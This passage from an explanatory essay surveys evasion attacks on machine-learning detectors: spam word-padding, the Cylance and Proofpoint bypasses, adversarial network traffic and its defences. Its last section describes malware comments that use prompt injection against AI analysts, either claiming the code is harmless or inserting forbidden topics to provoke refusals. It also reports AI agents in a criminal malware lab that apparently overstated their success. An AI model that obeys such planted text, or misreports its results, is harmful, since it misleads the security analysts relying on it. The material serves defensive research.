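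These results come from a test on a single spam message with very little header information, which real filters use heavily. Graham-Cumming notes that critics objected to the test for that reason.

A much larger test followed in 2005. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other used maximum entropy, a method that also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible. They then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through:

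| How the spammer finds the words | Naive Bayes: words added | Test messages sent | Maximum entropy: words added | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from public text | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Using the first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Searching for the best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The guesses in the first row were words much more common in ordinary English than in spam. Those figures overstate the attack's effectiveness, because each comes from the best of four collections of text. News articles were the best source against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where the spammer needed 735 words from them, compared with 149 from the best source. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them.

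For the other two rows, the spammer needs an account behind the filter to see which test messages arrive. The spammer starts with a message that the filter only just blocks. If adding a word gets that message through, the word is a good one. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate, missing 31% fewer spam messages, but it was easier to defeat this way because it gave some words very large weights. When Lowd and Meek retrained it to prefer smaller weights, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words.

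Retraining on the disguised spam worked much better. Before retraining, adding words from the best lists cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by over 99% for maximum entropy. Afterwards, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the retraining and test spam drew on the same lists of 1,000 words, so the experiment shows that a filter can recover from lists used to retrain it. A spammer who finds new lists faster than the operator retrains the filter would keep getting spam through.

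### One word, a thousand times

The attack was even easier against POPFile because it counted every repetition of a word, whereas SpamBayes counts a word once per message. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, took a spam message that POPFile had correctly caught and added one common English word 1,000 times. In the user's mail, the word was almost neutral, with a 54% probability of indicating ham. Each repetition multiplied the odds in favour of ham by only 1.15, but a thousand repetitions multiplied them by about 10⁶², so POPFile delivered the message.

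A randomly chosen common word would work an estimated 50% to 80% of the time, based on the word counts of several long-time users. This estimate was not checked by sending a large batch of spam.

Correcting POPFile's mistake made the problem worse, because the filter then recorded the word as having appeared 1,000 times in spam. After three such corrections, with three words chosen for the purpose, POPFile blocked a friendly note that contained them. The user's corrections had turned an evasion attack into a poisoning attack. Guillion and Graham-Cumming suggested limiting how often a word counts in one message, or ignoring words that are nearly neutral, as SpamBayes already did.

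### The contest as a game

Retraining adapts a filter to a disguise after spammers have used it. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to anticipate the disguise by treating spam filtering as a game between two players, each with possible gains and losses.

The spammer gains when a spam message gets through, but each change to the message reduces that gain. The best move is therefore the set of changes that brings the score below the threshold with the smallest total reduction, provided that reduction is less than the message is worth. In the main experiment, a delivered message was worth 20 and each added word subtracted 1, so the spammer would add up to 20 words.

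The filter then calculates what such a spammer would do. When a message *x′* arrives, it considers every spam message *x* that the spammer's best disguise, A, would turn into *x′*, and adds up their probabilities:

P_A(*x′*|spam) = Σ P(*x*|spam), over all *x* for which A(*x*) = *x′*

If *x′* could also be spam that needed no disguise, the filter adds that probability too. In the earlier example, a message that scores −0.4 and contains eight good words looks suspicious because removing any one of them would push it back over the threshold, as would be expected if a spammer had added only as many as necessary.

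Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. These are the results when the filter treated blocking a legitimate message as ten times as bad as missing a spam message:

| Filter and disguise | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no disguise | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, words added | 481 | 2 |
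| Game-playing filter, words added | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms swapped in | 408 | 2 |
| Game-playing filter, synonyms swapped in | 164 | 1 |

The spammer's complete success in the second row may be partly due to the mailing list, where technical terms from linguistics are unusually strong evidence that a message is legitimate. The filter's recovery depends on stronger assumptions. Each player knows what the other stands to gain and lose, the spammer knows the original filter exactly, and nobody has tampered with the training data. The spammer also always picks the disguise that takes the least effort and doesn't suspect that the filter has changed. Lowd and Meek called this combination unrealistic.

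The last two assumptions matter most. If the spammer in the example adds nine good words instead of eight, removing one still leaves the score below zero. The message then no longer disguises any spam with the fewest possible changes, so under the paper's formula the filter stops treating it as suspicious.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammers and the filter take turns adapting to each other, and the two sides never reached a stable outcome. After spammers used certain good words, the filter gave those words less weight as signs of legitimate mail. Spammers then dropped the words, the filter raised their weight again, and spammers went back to using them.

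### Copying Proofpoint's filter

In Lowd and Meek's attack, the spammer learned only whether each test message arrived. A spammer who can see the filter's numerical score learns far more. If adding a word lowers a message's score from 6 to 5.2, the spammer learns that the word takes off 0.8 points, even though the filter blocks both versions.

Proofpoint, a company that filters email for organisations, put such scores in the headers of the messages it processed. In 2019 researchers collected the scores and used them to train a model that imitated Proofpoint's. They could then study the copy to see which words earned good scores, without sending more messages to the live filter. *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of security flaws, warns that an attacker could use this knowledge to get malicious emails delivered. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the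 researchers did get past the live filter. Neither source gives a success rate or the number of messages tested.

In *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepted that every version of its email product was affected but rated the severity low, at 3.7 out of 10. The researchers had modelled an intermediate score from an engine that looks for spam but not viruses. Most customers also used a newer engine that updates continuously and scores mail separately for each recipient, which would make a single copied model much less useful. Proofpoint also said it updated its spam rules every five minutes. These arguments are reasonable, but the company published no test of how well the copied model worked against the full product.

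Some customers' mail servers had made the scores easier to collect. When a message went to an address that didn't exist, the server could bounce it back to the sender with the score still in the header. Proofpoint advised customers to reject such messages earlier, and said customers could remove the score header without making the filter less effective. Google's engineers had foreseen this problem by 2007, when they decided not to print scores in Gmail's headers.

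Hiding the score slows an attacker, but the verdict still reveals information about the filter. Lowd and Meek needed only about 3,000 to 4,000 verdicts to find useful words. Their companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, gave efficient methods for reconstructing enough of a filter that adds up weights to get past it. They also considered making the filter answer wrongly at random, but an attacker could repeat each test and average the answers, and honest users would have to put up with the mistakes.

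### Cylance and the trusted program

CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product that relied on a neural network instead of a list of known malware. In July 2019 the Australian firm Skylight Cyber reported that adding harmless text copied from a popular, trusted program to malicious files could make the product accept most of them. The added text did not change what the malware did.

The network used about 7,000 features of a file, many of which depended on the text inside it. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes a second mechanism that could override the network for certain families of programs, including the one whose text the researchers borrowed. They suspected that Cylance had once blocked this program by mistake, added an exception and then retrained the network to accept it, which made the network give too much weight to the program's text. If so, the weakness began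 as a fix for a false positive, like the exclusions that build up in detection rules.

The added text moved one well-known hacking tool from −852 to 999 on the product's scale, which runs from −1,000 for the most malicious files to 1,000 for the most harmless. Skylight then tried the method on the ten most common kinds of malware from May 2019, and all ten passed. In a larger collection of 384 malicious files, the most effective version of the method got 340 through, or 88.54%. Some of the altered files also ran on computers that Cylance was protecting.

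Skylight did not warn Cylance before publishing. Loeb (2019) criticised this as a departure from normal practice in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Skylight's chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, told SearchSecurity that he did not consider the problem a software vulnerability and that the research, including writing it up, had taken about a week (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*).

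BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied three days later that this was not a universal bypass, because it defeated only one part of the product and only in some circumstances. The bypass had a 50% success rate in the company's own tests, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). CERT observed that even at that rate, an attacker would need little effort to find a version that worked.

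The company added tampering checks to the program that extracts features, adjusted the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT expected these changes to block the particular text Skylight had used and make similar tricks harder to find, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly still let attackers fool the model. It based that judgement mainly on attacks against image recognition and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether files differed from images in this respect.

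BlackBerry Cylance asked SE Labs, a testing company, to check the fix. *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), which BlackBerry Cylance published in September, reports that SE Labs altered various kinds of malware with Skylight's method and others, and that the updated product caught every sample. The announcement doesn't include the number of samples or any information on whether the fix caused more false positives. The next day, Skylight reported that its trick still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to test the business edition.

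### Detectors that additions cannot reassure

A more thorough defence is to build a monotonic detector, one whose suspicion score never falls when someone adds content. If file *x′* has at least as much of every feature as file *x*, then *f*(*x′*) ≥ *f*(*x*), where *f* is the score. A detector that adds up weights is monotonic if none of the weights are negative, so the spammer's eight good words would not lower the score.

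However, a monotonic detector can't use evidence that a program is harmless. Suppose a banking app and a piece of spyware both ask to read text messages, and the main difference is that the banking app also contains a well-known bank's code. The detector can't treat the app as less suspicious because of that code, so it must either block both or find something else that only the spyware does. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that making an earlier malware classifier monotonic reduced its detection rate over time by 13%.

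The same principle works for tools that monitor software as it runs. Malware can try to hide among harmless actions, much as spam hides among harmless words. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) describes models in which each new line in a program's activity log can only raise the probability that the program is malicious. The monitor can therefore act as soon as that probability passes the threshold, because nothing the program does later can lower it.

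Monotonicity helps only if the attacker can't lower the features themselves. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, showed how much this matters for Windows malware. They compared EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, with 40 features they had chosen because an attacker without the source code would struggle to reduce them. They then ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught. All the detectors in this table combine many decision trees:

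| Detector | Accuracy (AUC) | Attacked files still caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, EMBER features | 97.5% | 75% |
| Monotonic, EMBER features | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary, 40 chosen features | 92.3% | 99% |
| Monotonic, 40 chosen features | 76.2% | 100% |

AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one, so random guessing would give an AUC of 50%. With the EMBER features, the monotonic detector was less accurate and no harder to fool. Some of those features are proportions, which fall when an attacker adds other material. If one byte value makes up 10 of a file's 100 bytes, adding 100 bytes with other values cuts its share from 10% to 5%.

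Most of the resistance to attack came from choosing better features. The ordinary detector with the 40 features resisted nearly every attack, and making it monotonic stopped the last 1% but lowered its AUC by 16 points. Another approach used 1,033 example attacks to identify the EMBER features that attackers had never lowered, and kept only those. An ordinary detector trained on these features reached an AUC of 93.8%, and none of the attacks succeeded against it.

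Although a monotonic detector looks worse on these figures, its protection doesn't depend on which attacks the researchers tried. With suitable features, no amount of added content can help a malicious file evade it. The 99% detector was tested against attacks limited to 60 seconds per file, so a patient attacker might still find a way past it.

### Android detectors in 2026

Since the spam experiments, researchers have used added content against other detectors, including one for phishing pages in Google's Chrome browser. The underlying weakness is still common. According to *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), many leading Android malware detectors list an app's features, such as the permissions it requests, and start by adding up learned weights for them. Even neural networks do this in their first layer, so harmless features can cancel out malicious ones before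 the later layers process them.

Herzog and colleagues replaced the sum with a maximum. Suppose the message that scored +6 contained two suspicious phrases, one worth 4 and the other 2. Eight good words bring the sum down to −0.4, but the largest single value stays at 4 however many good words are added. A single maximum would ignore most of the evidence, so their detector, MalSets, calculates many maximums, each sensitive to a different combination of properties. It then adds them up using only positive weights, which makes the final score monotonic.

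MalSets also uses features that older detectors ignore. Most detectors use only a fixed list of features chosen during training. In the collection used for the tests, 85% of the distinct features in apps from the test period had never appeared in the training year, and a typical list of 10,000 features covered only about 27% of an app's features. MalSets uses a general language model to turn each feature's name into numbers, even if the name is new.

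The tests compared MalSets with twelve existing detectors on 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024. Five simulated attackers could each add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The weakest chose pieces at random, and the strongest had full knowledge of the detector and always picked the piece that lowered the score most. None of them got MalSets to miss any malware it had originally detected. MalSets also had the best F1 score of all the detectors under attack and matched the best of them when there was no attack. It therefore largely avoids the loss of performance seen in earlier monotonic detectors, at least on this collection.

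Herzog and colleagues studied only attacks that add content. They excluded attacks that remove or obscure suspicious code, though they consider such attacks feasible. They calculated the effects of the added code from stored measurements, which is a sound way to test a detector's arithmetic but doesn't show that every altered app would work.

Because additions to a file can only raise a monotonic detector's suspicion score, an attacker who can insert material into someone else's harmless file may also be able to get it blocked, and the owner can't add anything to compensate. Large apps with many components might trigger more false positives for the same reason.

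### Several layers, and attackers who test them

Because no single classifier is safe, CERT advised organisations to check files in more than one place, such as the mail server, the network and the computer itself. It told vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning. Skylight drew the same conclusion and recommended using learned models mainly for unknown threats. If an altered file has an 88% chance of passing the classifier and a hypothetical 20% chance of passing an independent check on its behaviour, it has about an 18% chance of passing both. Adding checks gives customers more systems to maintain and, unless the checks confirm each other's findings, more false alarms.

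Extra layers help less if attackers can buy the whole product and test their malware on it. Malware developers used to do this testing by hand, but AI agents can now do much of it. In June 2026 the security company Sophos described a laboratory in which an attacker used several agents to develop malware and test it against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. According to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*, the agents read published security research, prepared experiments, ran them and wrote up the results. They tried more than 70 evasion techniques. Sophos linked the activity to an active ransomware group.

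According to the laboratory's documents, the malware became steadily better at avoiding detection, but the test data Sophos recovered did not support this. Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence, thought the language models had probably made up some of the reported success. The case is good evidence that criminals have automated their testing, but weak evidence that automation has made their malware much harder to catch. The testing also exposed the attacker, because Sophos began investigating after malicious files from a test folder set off alerts on a computer running its software.

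## Attack traffic altered to look normal: laboratory results and real networks

Spammers and the researchers who fooled Cylance had to search for harmless content to outweigh the bad. Someone with a copy of the detector can instead calculate which changes will fool it. Researchers have tried this on intrusion detectors many times, often with dramatic results. But most of these experiments changed numbers in a table and sent no traffic, so it is unclear how well the results apply to real networks.

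### Calculating a small change

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal weights to reduce its errors. The training program repeatedly calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. An attacker can calculate the gradient for the input features instead, to find which way to change each one to increase the error.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, in 2014:

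*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the original list of features, *x*′ is the altered list, and *y* is the correct label, such as "attack". θ stands for the detector's weights. L is the loss, a penalty that grows as the detector becomes less confident of the correct label. ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the features. The sign function keeps only the direction for each feature, +1 or −1, and ε sets how far every feature moves. The attacker changes *x* to increase the loss, which training reduces by changing θ.

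Many tiny changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose a simple detector calculates a score by multiplying each of 30 features by 2 or −2 and adding the results. Changing one feature by 0.05 changes the score by only 0.1, but changing all 30 by that amount, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 3. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically change by about 0.5.

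A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. It pulls back any feature that has moved more than ε from its starting value.

Both methods require the detector's weights. An attacker who doesn't have them can train a substitute detector on similar data, calculate changes that fool the substitute, and hope they also fool the real one. When they do, researchers say the attack transfers. Transfer also works against a random forest, which has no useful gradient because its decision trees' outputs change in jumps.

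### Traffic that no machine can send

The features of network traffic depend on each other, unlike the pixels of an image, which an attacker can change one at a time. Suppose a connection sends 10 packets with a total of 5,000 bytes, so the mean packet size is 500 bytes. An attacker who follows the gradient may end up with 10.2 packets, 4,900 bytes and a mean of 510. But a computer can't send a fifth of a packet, and 10.2 packets averaging 510 bytes would contain 5,202 bytes, not 4,900.

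Altered traffic may be useless to the attacker even if a computer could send it. A flood of requests slowed to the pace of ordinary browsing would look harmless, but it would no longer overwhelm the server.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains lists of numbers, from the problem space, which contains the actual programs, documents or packets. An attack in the problem space must meet four conditions. The attacker must be able to make the changes, the altered item must still do its job, it must look plausible to a person inspecting it, and it must survive routine processing, such as the removal of unused code.

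Meeting these conditions usually changes other features too, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. If the attacker wants to change the features *x* by δ, the real item ends up with:

*x* + δ + η

The extra term η contains the side effects, which may help or hurt the attacker. In the example, the attacker could raise the number of packets from 10 to 12 by splitting the same data into smaller pieces. But each new packet needs its own header, usually at least 40 bytes, so the total rises to about 5,080 bytes. The receiving computer may also send more acknowledgements, which changes the features of the reply.

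Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the same limits. The reverse isn't true unless the attacker can set every feature freely, as with the pixels of an image. A successful feature-space attack therefore doesn't always mean that a real attack is possible.

They also showed that attackers can sometimes take the remaining steps. Unlike many malware experiments, theirs produced actual apps. They copied pieces of code from harmless Android apps, along with everything each piece needed to run, into malicious apps. Assuming that the attacker knew everything about the detector, they evaded DREBIN, a well-known detector that adds up weights, in a few minutes per app on average. The experiment used a collection of about 170,000 apps.

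Network traffic is harder for an attacker to control than a file, because the attacker determines only one side of the connection. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), researchers altered malicious traffic in a computer's memory, which clearly shifted the detector's scores. When they saved the traffic as an ordinary packet recording and read it back, the scores returned almost to their original level. The study tested only one detector, but a researcher who skipped the saving step would have reported a successful attack.

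Some attacks do work on actual traffic. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes one in which a program predicts the features of a connection still in progress and a second program chooses how to alter the next outgoing packets. The attack evaded most of the detectors tested at least 64.2% of the time. Soltani and colleagues cite another traffic attack that succeeded more than 97% of the time, and 50% of the time after its developers added a defence. However, because real packets are difficult to alter, success rates from feature tables are a poor estimate of the danger.

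### Three experiments from 2026

Three attack studies from 2026 still relied on feature tables, and none reports sending the altered traffic over a network. They differ in how much the attacker knows and which features the attacker may change.

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of detector, two neural networks and a random forest, on 1.2 million records of traffic from internet-connected devices. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the neural networks and allowed changes to all 30 features. They attacked the random forest with examples designed to fool the convolutional network. The table shows the share of records that each detector classified correctly.

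| Alteration | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| One step, ε = 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| 40 steps, ε = 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| One step, ε = 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| 40 steps, ε = 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The random forest was the most accurate detector on unaltered traffic but failed after the smallest change, a shift in each feature of a hundredth of its standard deviation. Raj and colleagues attribute this to the sharp thresholds in its decision trees and recommend convolutional networks for real use.

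The results are too weak to support that recommendation. The 30 features include each connection's identification number and time. If the forest had learned when the laboratory ran its attacks, as other detectors have, it might fail when those times shifted slightly, and that failure would have little to do with evasion on a real network. The accuracy figures also treat mistaking one kind of attack for another as an error, although either answer would raise an alarm. The "convolutional" network consists of ordinary fully connected layers, so the comparison reveals little about convolutional networks. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations would produce "broken network packet samples".

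Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation*, kept closer to what an attacker could do. Their attacker has no access to the detector and trains a substitute for it. The attacker can directly change only a connection's duration and the number of packets and bytes sent. Totals and rates change as a result, while the protocol, the port numbers and the victim's replies stay fixed.

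The method needs no gradient. It moves a malicious record towards the average harmless one, trying each of the seven combinations of the three features, and takes a larger step if none works. It stops when the substitute model labels the record harmless, or after ten rounds.

Debicha and colleagues tested altered attack traffic on four types of detector, using two public collections of device traffic, BoT-IoT and ToN-IoT. All four detectors scored above 90% before the traffic was altered. Afterwards, they caught an average of 49% to 64% of the attacks, depending on the detector. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, went from catching every distributed denial-of-service attack in BoT-IoT to catching 14%. Most changes to duration were about a second or less.

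The researchers gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage by splitting each dataset in half between attacker and defender. The attacker's substitute model therefore learned from traffic recorded on the defender's own network, whereas a real outsider would have to imitate that network. The ToN-IoT dataset also has serious labelling faults. Debicha and colleagues explain how an attacker could delay, add or pad packets, but they report results only for altered records. In practice, an extra packet might prompt an extra reply, which would change a feature they treated as fixed.

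Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested how well attack records altered to fool one neural network also fool other detectors. The study used eight methods to alter the records, then tested them on 15 detectors, including the original network. The data came from a collection that combines several intrusion datasets, and Alatawi states that the results do not show whether anyone could send traffic matching the altered records.

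How well attacks transferred from the substitute to the target detectors depended heavily on the method. The fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and DeepFool had median success rates of 82% to 88% across the detectors, while others transferred much less well. An attacker with a substitute may therefore succeed without knowing what kind of detector the victim uses, but a method that works perfectly on the substitute can still fail on the target.

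### Defences, and attackers who know about them

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the defender alters known attacks, labels them as attacks and adds them to the training data. Another is an ensemble, which combines the results of several detectors in the hope that they make different mistakes. Alatawi tested the two defences separately and then together. The table shows the share of altered attacks that passed as normal traffic.

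| Attack method | Ensemble alone | Adversarial training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95% | 3% | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L∞ version) | 9% | 39% | 0% |

An ensemble alone did almost nothing against the two gradient methods in the first rows, probably because its members shared the same weaknesses. The combined defence reduced the average success rate to 3%. (The paper gives the average without any defence as 41% in its abstract but 56% in its results.)

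The combined defence had trained on examples from all eight methods, so this was a test against familiar attacks. A second classifier in the same study identified, with 97% accuracy, which method had altered a record, so each method evidently leaves recognisable traces. A detector may learn to spot those traces, including combinations of features that could not occur in real packets, instead of learning to recognise disguised attacks.

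Evidence on the value of adversarial training is mixed. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, found that it slightly lowered an ensemble's average accuracy under attack, from 80.9% to 80.3%. They had trained the ensemble on projected gradient descent attacks, but the ordinary ensemble already handled most gradient attacks well. It was mainly weak against cruder changes, such as random noise added to every feature, and the training did not help with those. Adversarial training seems to help mainly against attacks that resemble the training examples.

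A third defence rejects unusual traffic, even if the main detector classifies it as harmless. Soltani and colleagues combined seven classifiers and passed anything they classified as harmless to an autoencoder, the kind of network used in the water-plant detectors. If the autoencoder reconstructed a record badly, the system treated it as an attack. On the NSL-KDD dataset, the autoencoder raised the detection rate from 72% to 78%. Adversarial training alone raised it to 90%, and the two together raised it to 93%.

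The autoencoder added almost nothing on UNSW-NB15. A single classifier that compares each record with its nearest neighbours, and had no adversarial training, did better than the whole system on that dataset. Its F1 score was 83, against 79 for the system, when the tests included both kinds of altered traffic.

Rejecting odd traffic also causes false alarms. Soltani and colleagues set the autoencoder's threshold so that 5% of the records in a validation set exceeded it. If the validation records were harmless and typical, a site like Axelsson's, with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day, would get about 5,000 false alarms daily.

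Debicha and colleagues tried a related defence, using 13 small detectors that each check one feature for signs of manipulation. It raised average detection of altered attacks to between 60% and 74%. But in one combination of defender and substitute, one version of the defence lowered detection from 50% to 39%. They trained the detectors on examples from their own attack, so the detectors may do worse against a different attack.

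An attacker who knows about a defence can take it into account when altering traffic. After adversarial training, the attacker can calculate new changes against the retrained detector. If an autoencoder checks for odd traffic, the attacker can look for a change that fools the main detector and keeps the reconstruction error below the threshold. This search is harder and may fail, but a defender can't tell whether it will from tests against attackers who ignore the defence. Alatawi, Debicha and colleagues, and Soltani and colleagues did not report tests against attackers who account for the defence.

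Olukola and Rahimi's system, AMDS, combines six classifiers. It gives each record a suspicion score based on how uncertain the classifiers are, how much they disagree and how far the record is from normal traffic. That distance also determines which classifiers get the most weight. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the system, AMDS was 94.4% accurate, and the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time.

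This result provides little evidence that the new parts of the system helped. The attack was supposed to lower the suspicion score while still fooling the classifiers, but it did not lower the score at all, so a better search might have done more damage. The score had also flagged only 3.1% of the altered records, although Olukola and Rahimi had set its threshold to flag 10% of clean ones. The ordinary ensemble, without the suspicion score, was correct 95.8% of the time against the same attack. Olukola and Rahimi say they tried only two such attacks and that the results are not a guarantee.

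AMDS improved average accuracy across seven ordinary attacks from 80.9% to 84.8%. All of the gain came from two crude alterations, random noise and a small shift in every feature. Against the five gradient attacks, AMDS was slightly less accurate than the ordinary ensemble. It also brought no gain on UNSW-NB15, where its accuracy was 52.7% and the ordinary ensemble's was 52.9%.

Pierazzi and colleagues provide better evidence about informed attackers. They tested a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly, so that an attacker has to change more features. Their attacker knew about the hardening and evaded this version too, using actual apps, although the attack took more work.

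### How real attackers behave

Calculated evasion matters less if attackers have easier options. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that they do. The team, which included researchers from Meta and the security company Norton as well as universities, says abundant real-world evidence suggests that actual attackers use simple tactics.

Apruzzese and colleagues' evidence includes 100 phishing pages that they describe as evasive and entries to a 2021 contest in which participants tried to fool phishing detectors. The pages are better evidence about criminals, since contestants have different motives and a different target. But 100 pages are too few to rule out rare methods. Even if the sample was random and none of the pages was made using a gradient, up to about 3% of all such pages could have been.

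*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders do not have a deployed detector's gradients and that intrusion detectors are not designed to answer outsiders' queries. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others that found no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade intrusion detection. It considers blind changes, which require no knowledge of the detector, the most practical attacks. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) says that detectors that keep changing are especially difficult targets, because an attacker's calculations may be out of date by the time of the attack.

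Documented attacks on real products may be weak evidence of what criminals do. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a public list kept by MITRE. One recurring problem was that academics had carried out the attack without malice, sometimes against a product in use, and it was unclear who else would want to do so. Researchers were also behind the Proofpoint and Cylance cases, although a spammer or malware author would have had an obvious reason to use either method.

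Other researchers argue that automation makes refined attacks quick and easy. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, notes that once someone has written the software for an attack, it can run automatically on a large scale. Pierazzi and colleagues needed only minutes to disguise each app, and conclude that criminals could realistically sell disguised malware as a service. Debicha and colleagues needed less than two seconds on average to alter a record. These times exclude the work of building a good substitute model and, for network traffic, of turning the altered record into packets.

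These results all come from laboratories, and none of the studies documents a criminal using such a method. The closest field evidence is the malware laboratory that Sophos found, which shows that attackers have started to automate their experiments. But its AI agents tested malware against actual products, which resembles the spammers' trial and error more than calculating a gradient.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who follows the same procedure as a gradient attack but tries changes at random and keeps the best one. This takes more attempts, but automated attempts take little effort. An attacker who can run a copy of the detector might therefore get similar results without computing a gradient.

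The lack of known cases is hard to interpret, because an attack that evades detection may never be recorded. Even a defender who captures a padded packet can't tell from it whether the attacker calculated the padding or guessed it. Still, attackers who can succeed with a simple delay have little reason to do anything harder, so I think Apruzzese and colleagues are probably right about most attacks so far. The argument about automation is mainly about what attackers could do next. A defender with limited time should start by sending delayed, padded and divided attack traffic through a test network, since an attacker can make these changes without ever having seen the detector.

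## Malware that addresses the AI analyst

If the detector is a language model, an attacker can try to manipulate it by writing to it, without calculating gradients or collecting lists of harmless words. Some malware now contains sentences meant for a model that may be reading the file on an analyst's behalf, and attackers can put similar text in logs and emails that models read.

### How the attacker's text reaches the model

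Security teams receive more alarms than people can investigate, so some have language models do part of the reading. VirusTotal's Code Insight explains in plain language what a piece of code does, and Microsoft Defender offers an AI analysis of suspicious files, as Choi, Jung and colleagues note in *ALIBI* (2026).

A large program contains more data than a model can take in at once, so another program usually extracts the useful parts first. These include readable text inside the file, the names of the system functions it uses, and details such as its version number. The model then receives the analyst's question and the extracted material as one long text. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, an article about one recent attack, reports that today's models have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. A model may therefore follow a sentence in the file as if the analyst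 had written it, which makes prompt injection possible.

Someone who writes a password-stealing script can add a comment to it, which is a note for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the script. A signature scanner treats the comment as more bytes, but a language model may take it as information about the script. Adding the comment takes almost no effort and doesn't change what the malware does. Adding good words to spam was just as easy, but those words could only shift a score, while text planted for a language model can also change what the model does next.

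Attackers plant text for three purposes. Many want the tool to judge the file harmless, which can let it through directly. Others want a refusal, so they mention a subject that the model's developer has trained it not to discuss, hoping the model will stop before it reaches the malicious code. This helps the attacker only if nobody follows up the refusal. If the tool can run commands, an attacker may want it to take an action, such as starting the malware, which can compromise the analyst's own computer.

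### From FRUITSHELL to GuardBreaker

The earliest known example is FRUITSHELL, a short script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. Its first two lines are a comment, addressed to AI systems, that describes the script as a harmless prime number generator. The script contains no code for generating prime numbers, as Fetterman (2026) points out in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a study from Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco.

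According to Expert Insights' *New AI-Enabled Malware Adapts Its Behavior Mid-Attack*, Google has reported FRUITSHELL in real use, but the script was also publicly available. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes it as a tool for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, so the comment may have begun as an experiment. In the 15 months after someone first uploaded FRUITSHELL to VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine unrelated scripts from at least four actors. The copying shows people thought the comment was worth trying, but there is no known case of it fooling a product.

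Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a second sample, a malware prototype found that June, with text meant to make a model discard its instructions. The attempt failed when Check Point ran the file through its own AI analysis system. The model labelled the file malicious and identified the attempted prompt injection.

In the Hades campaign of June 2026, attackers targeted programmers by putting malicious packages in PyPI, a public collection of downloadable Python code. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) reports that one file had a long comment before the malicious code, containing fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons. The attackers wanted AI models to refuse to analyse the file. ESET adds that another security company, StepSecurity, found text in the same campaign instructing any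 model to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean.

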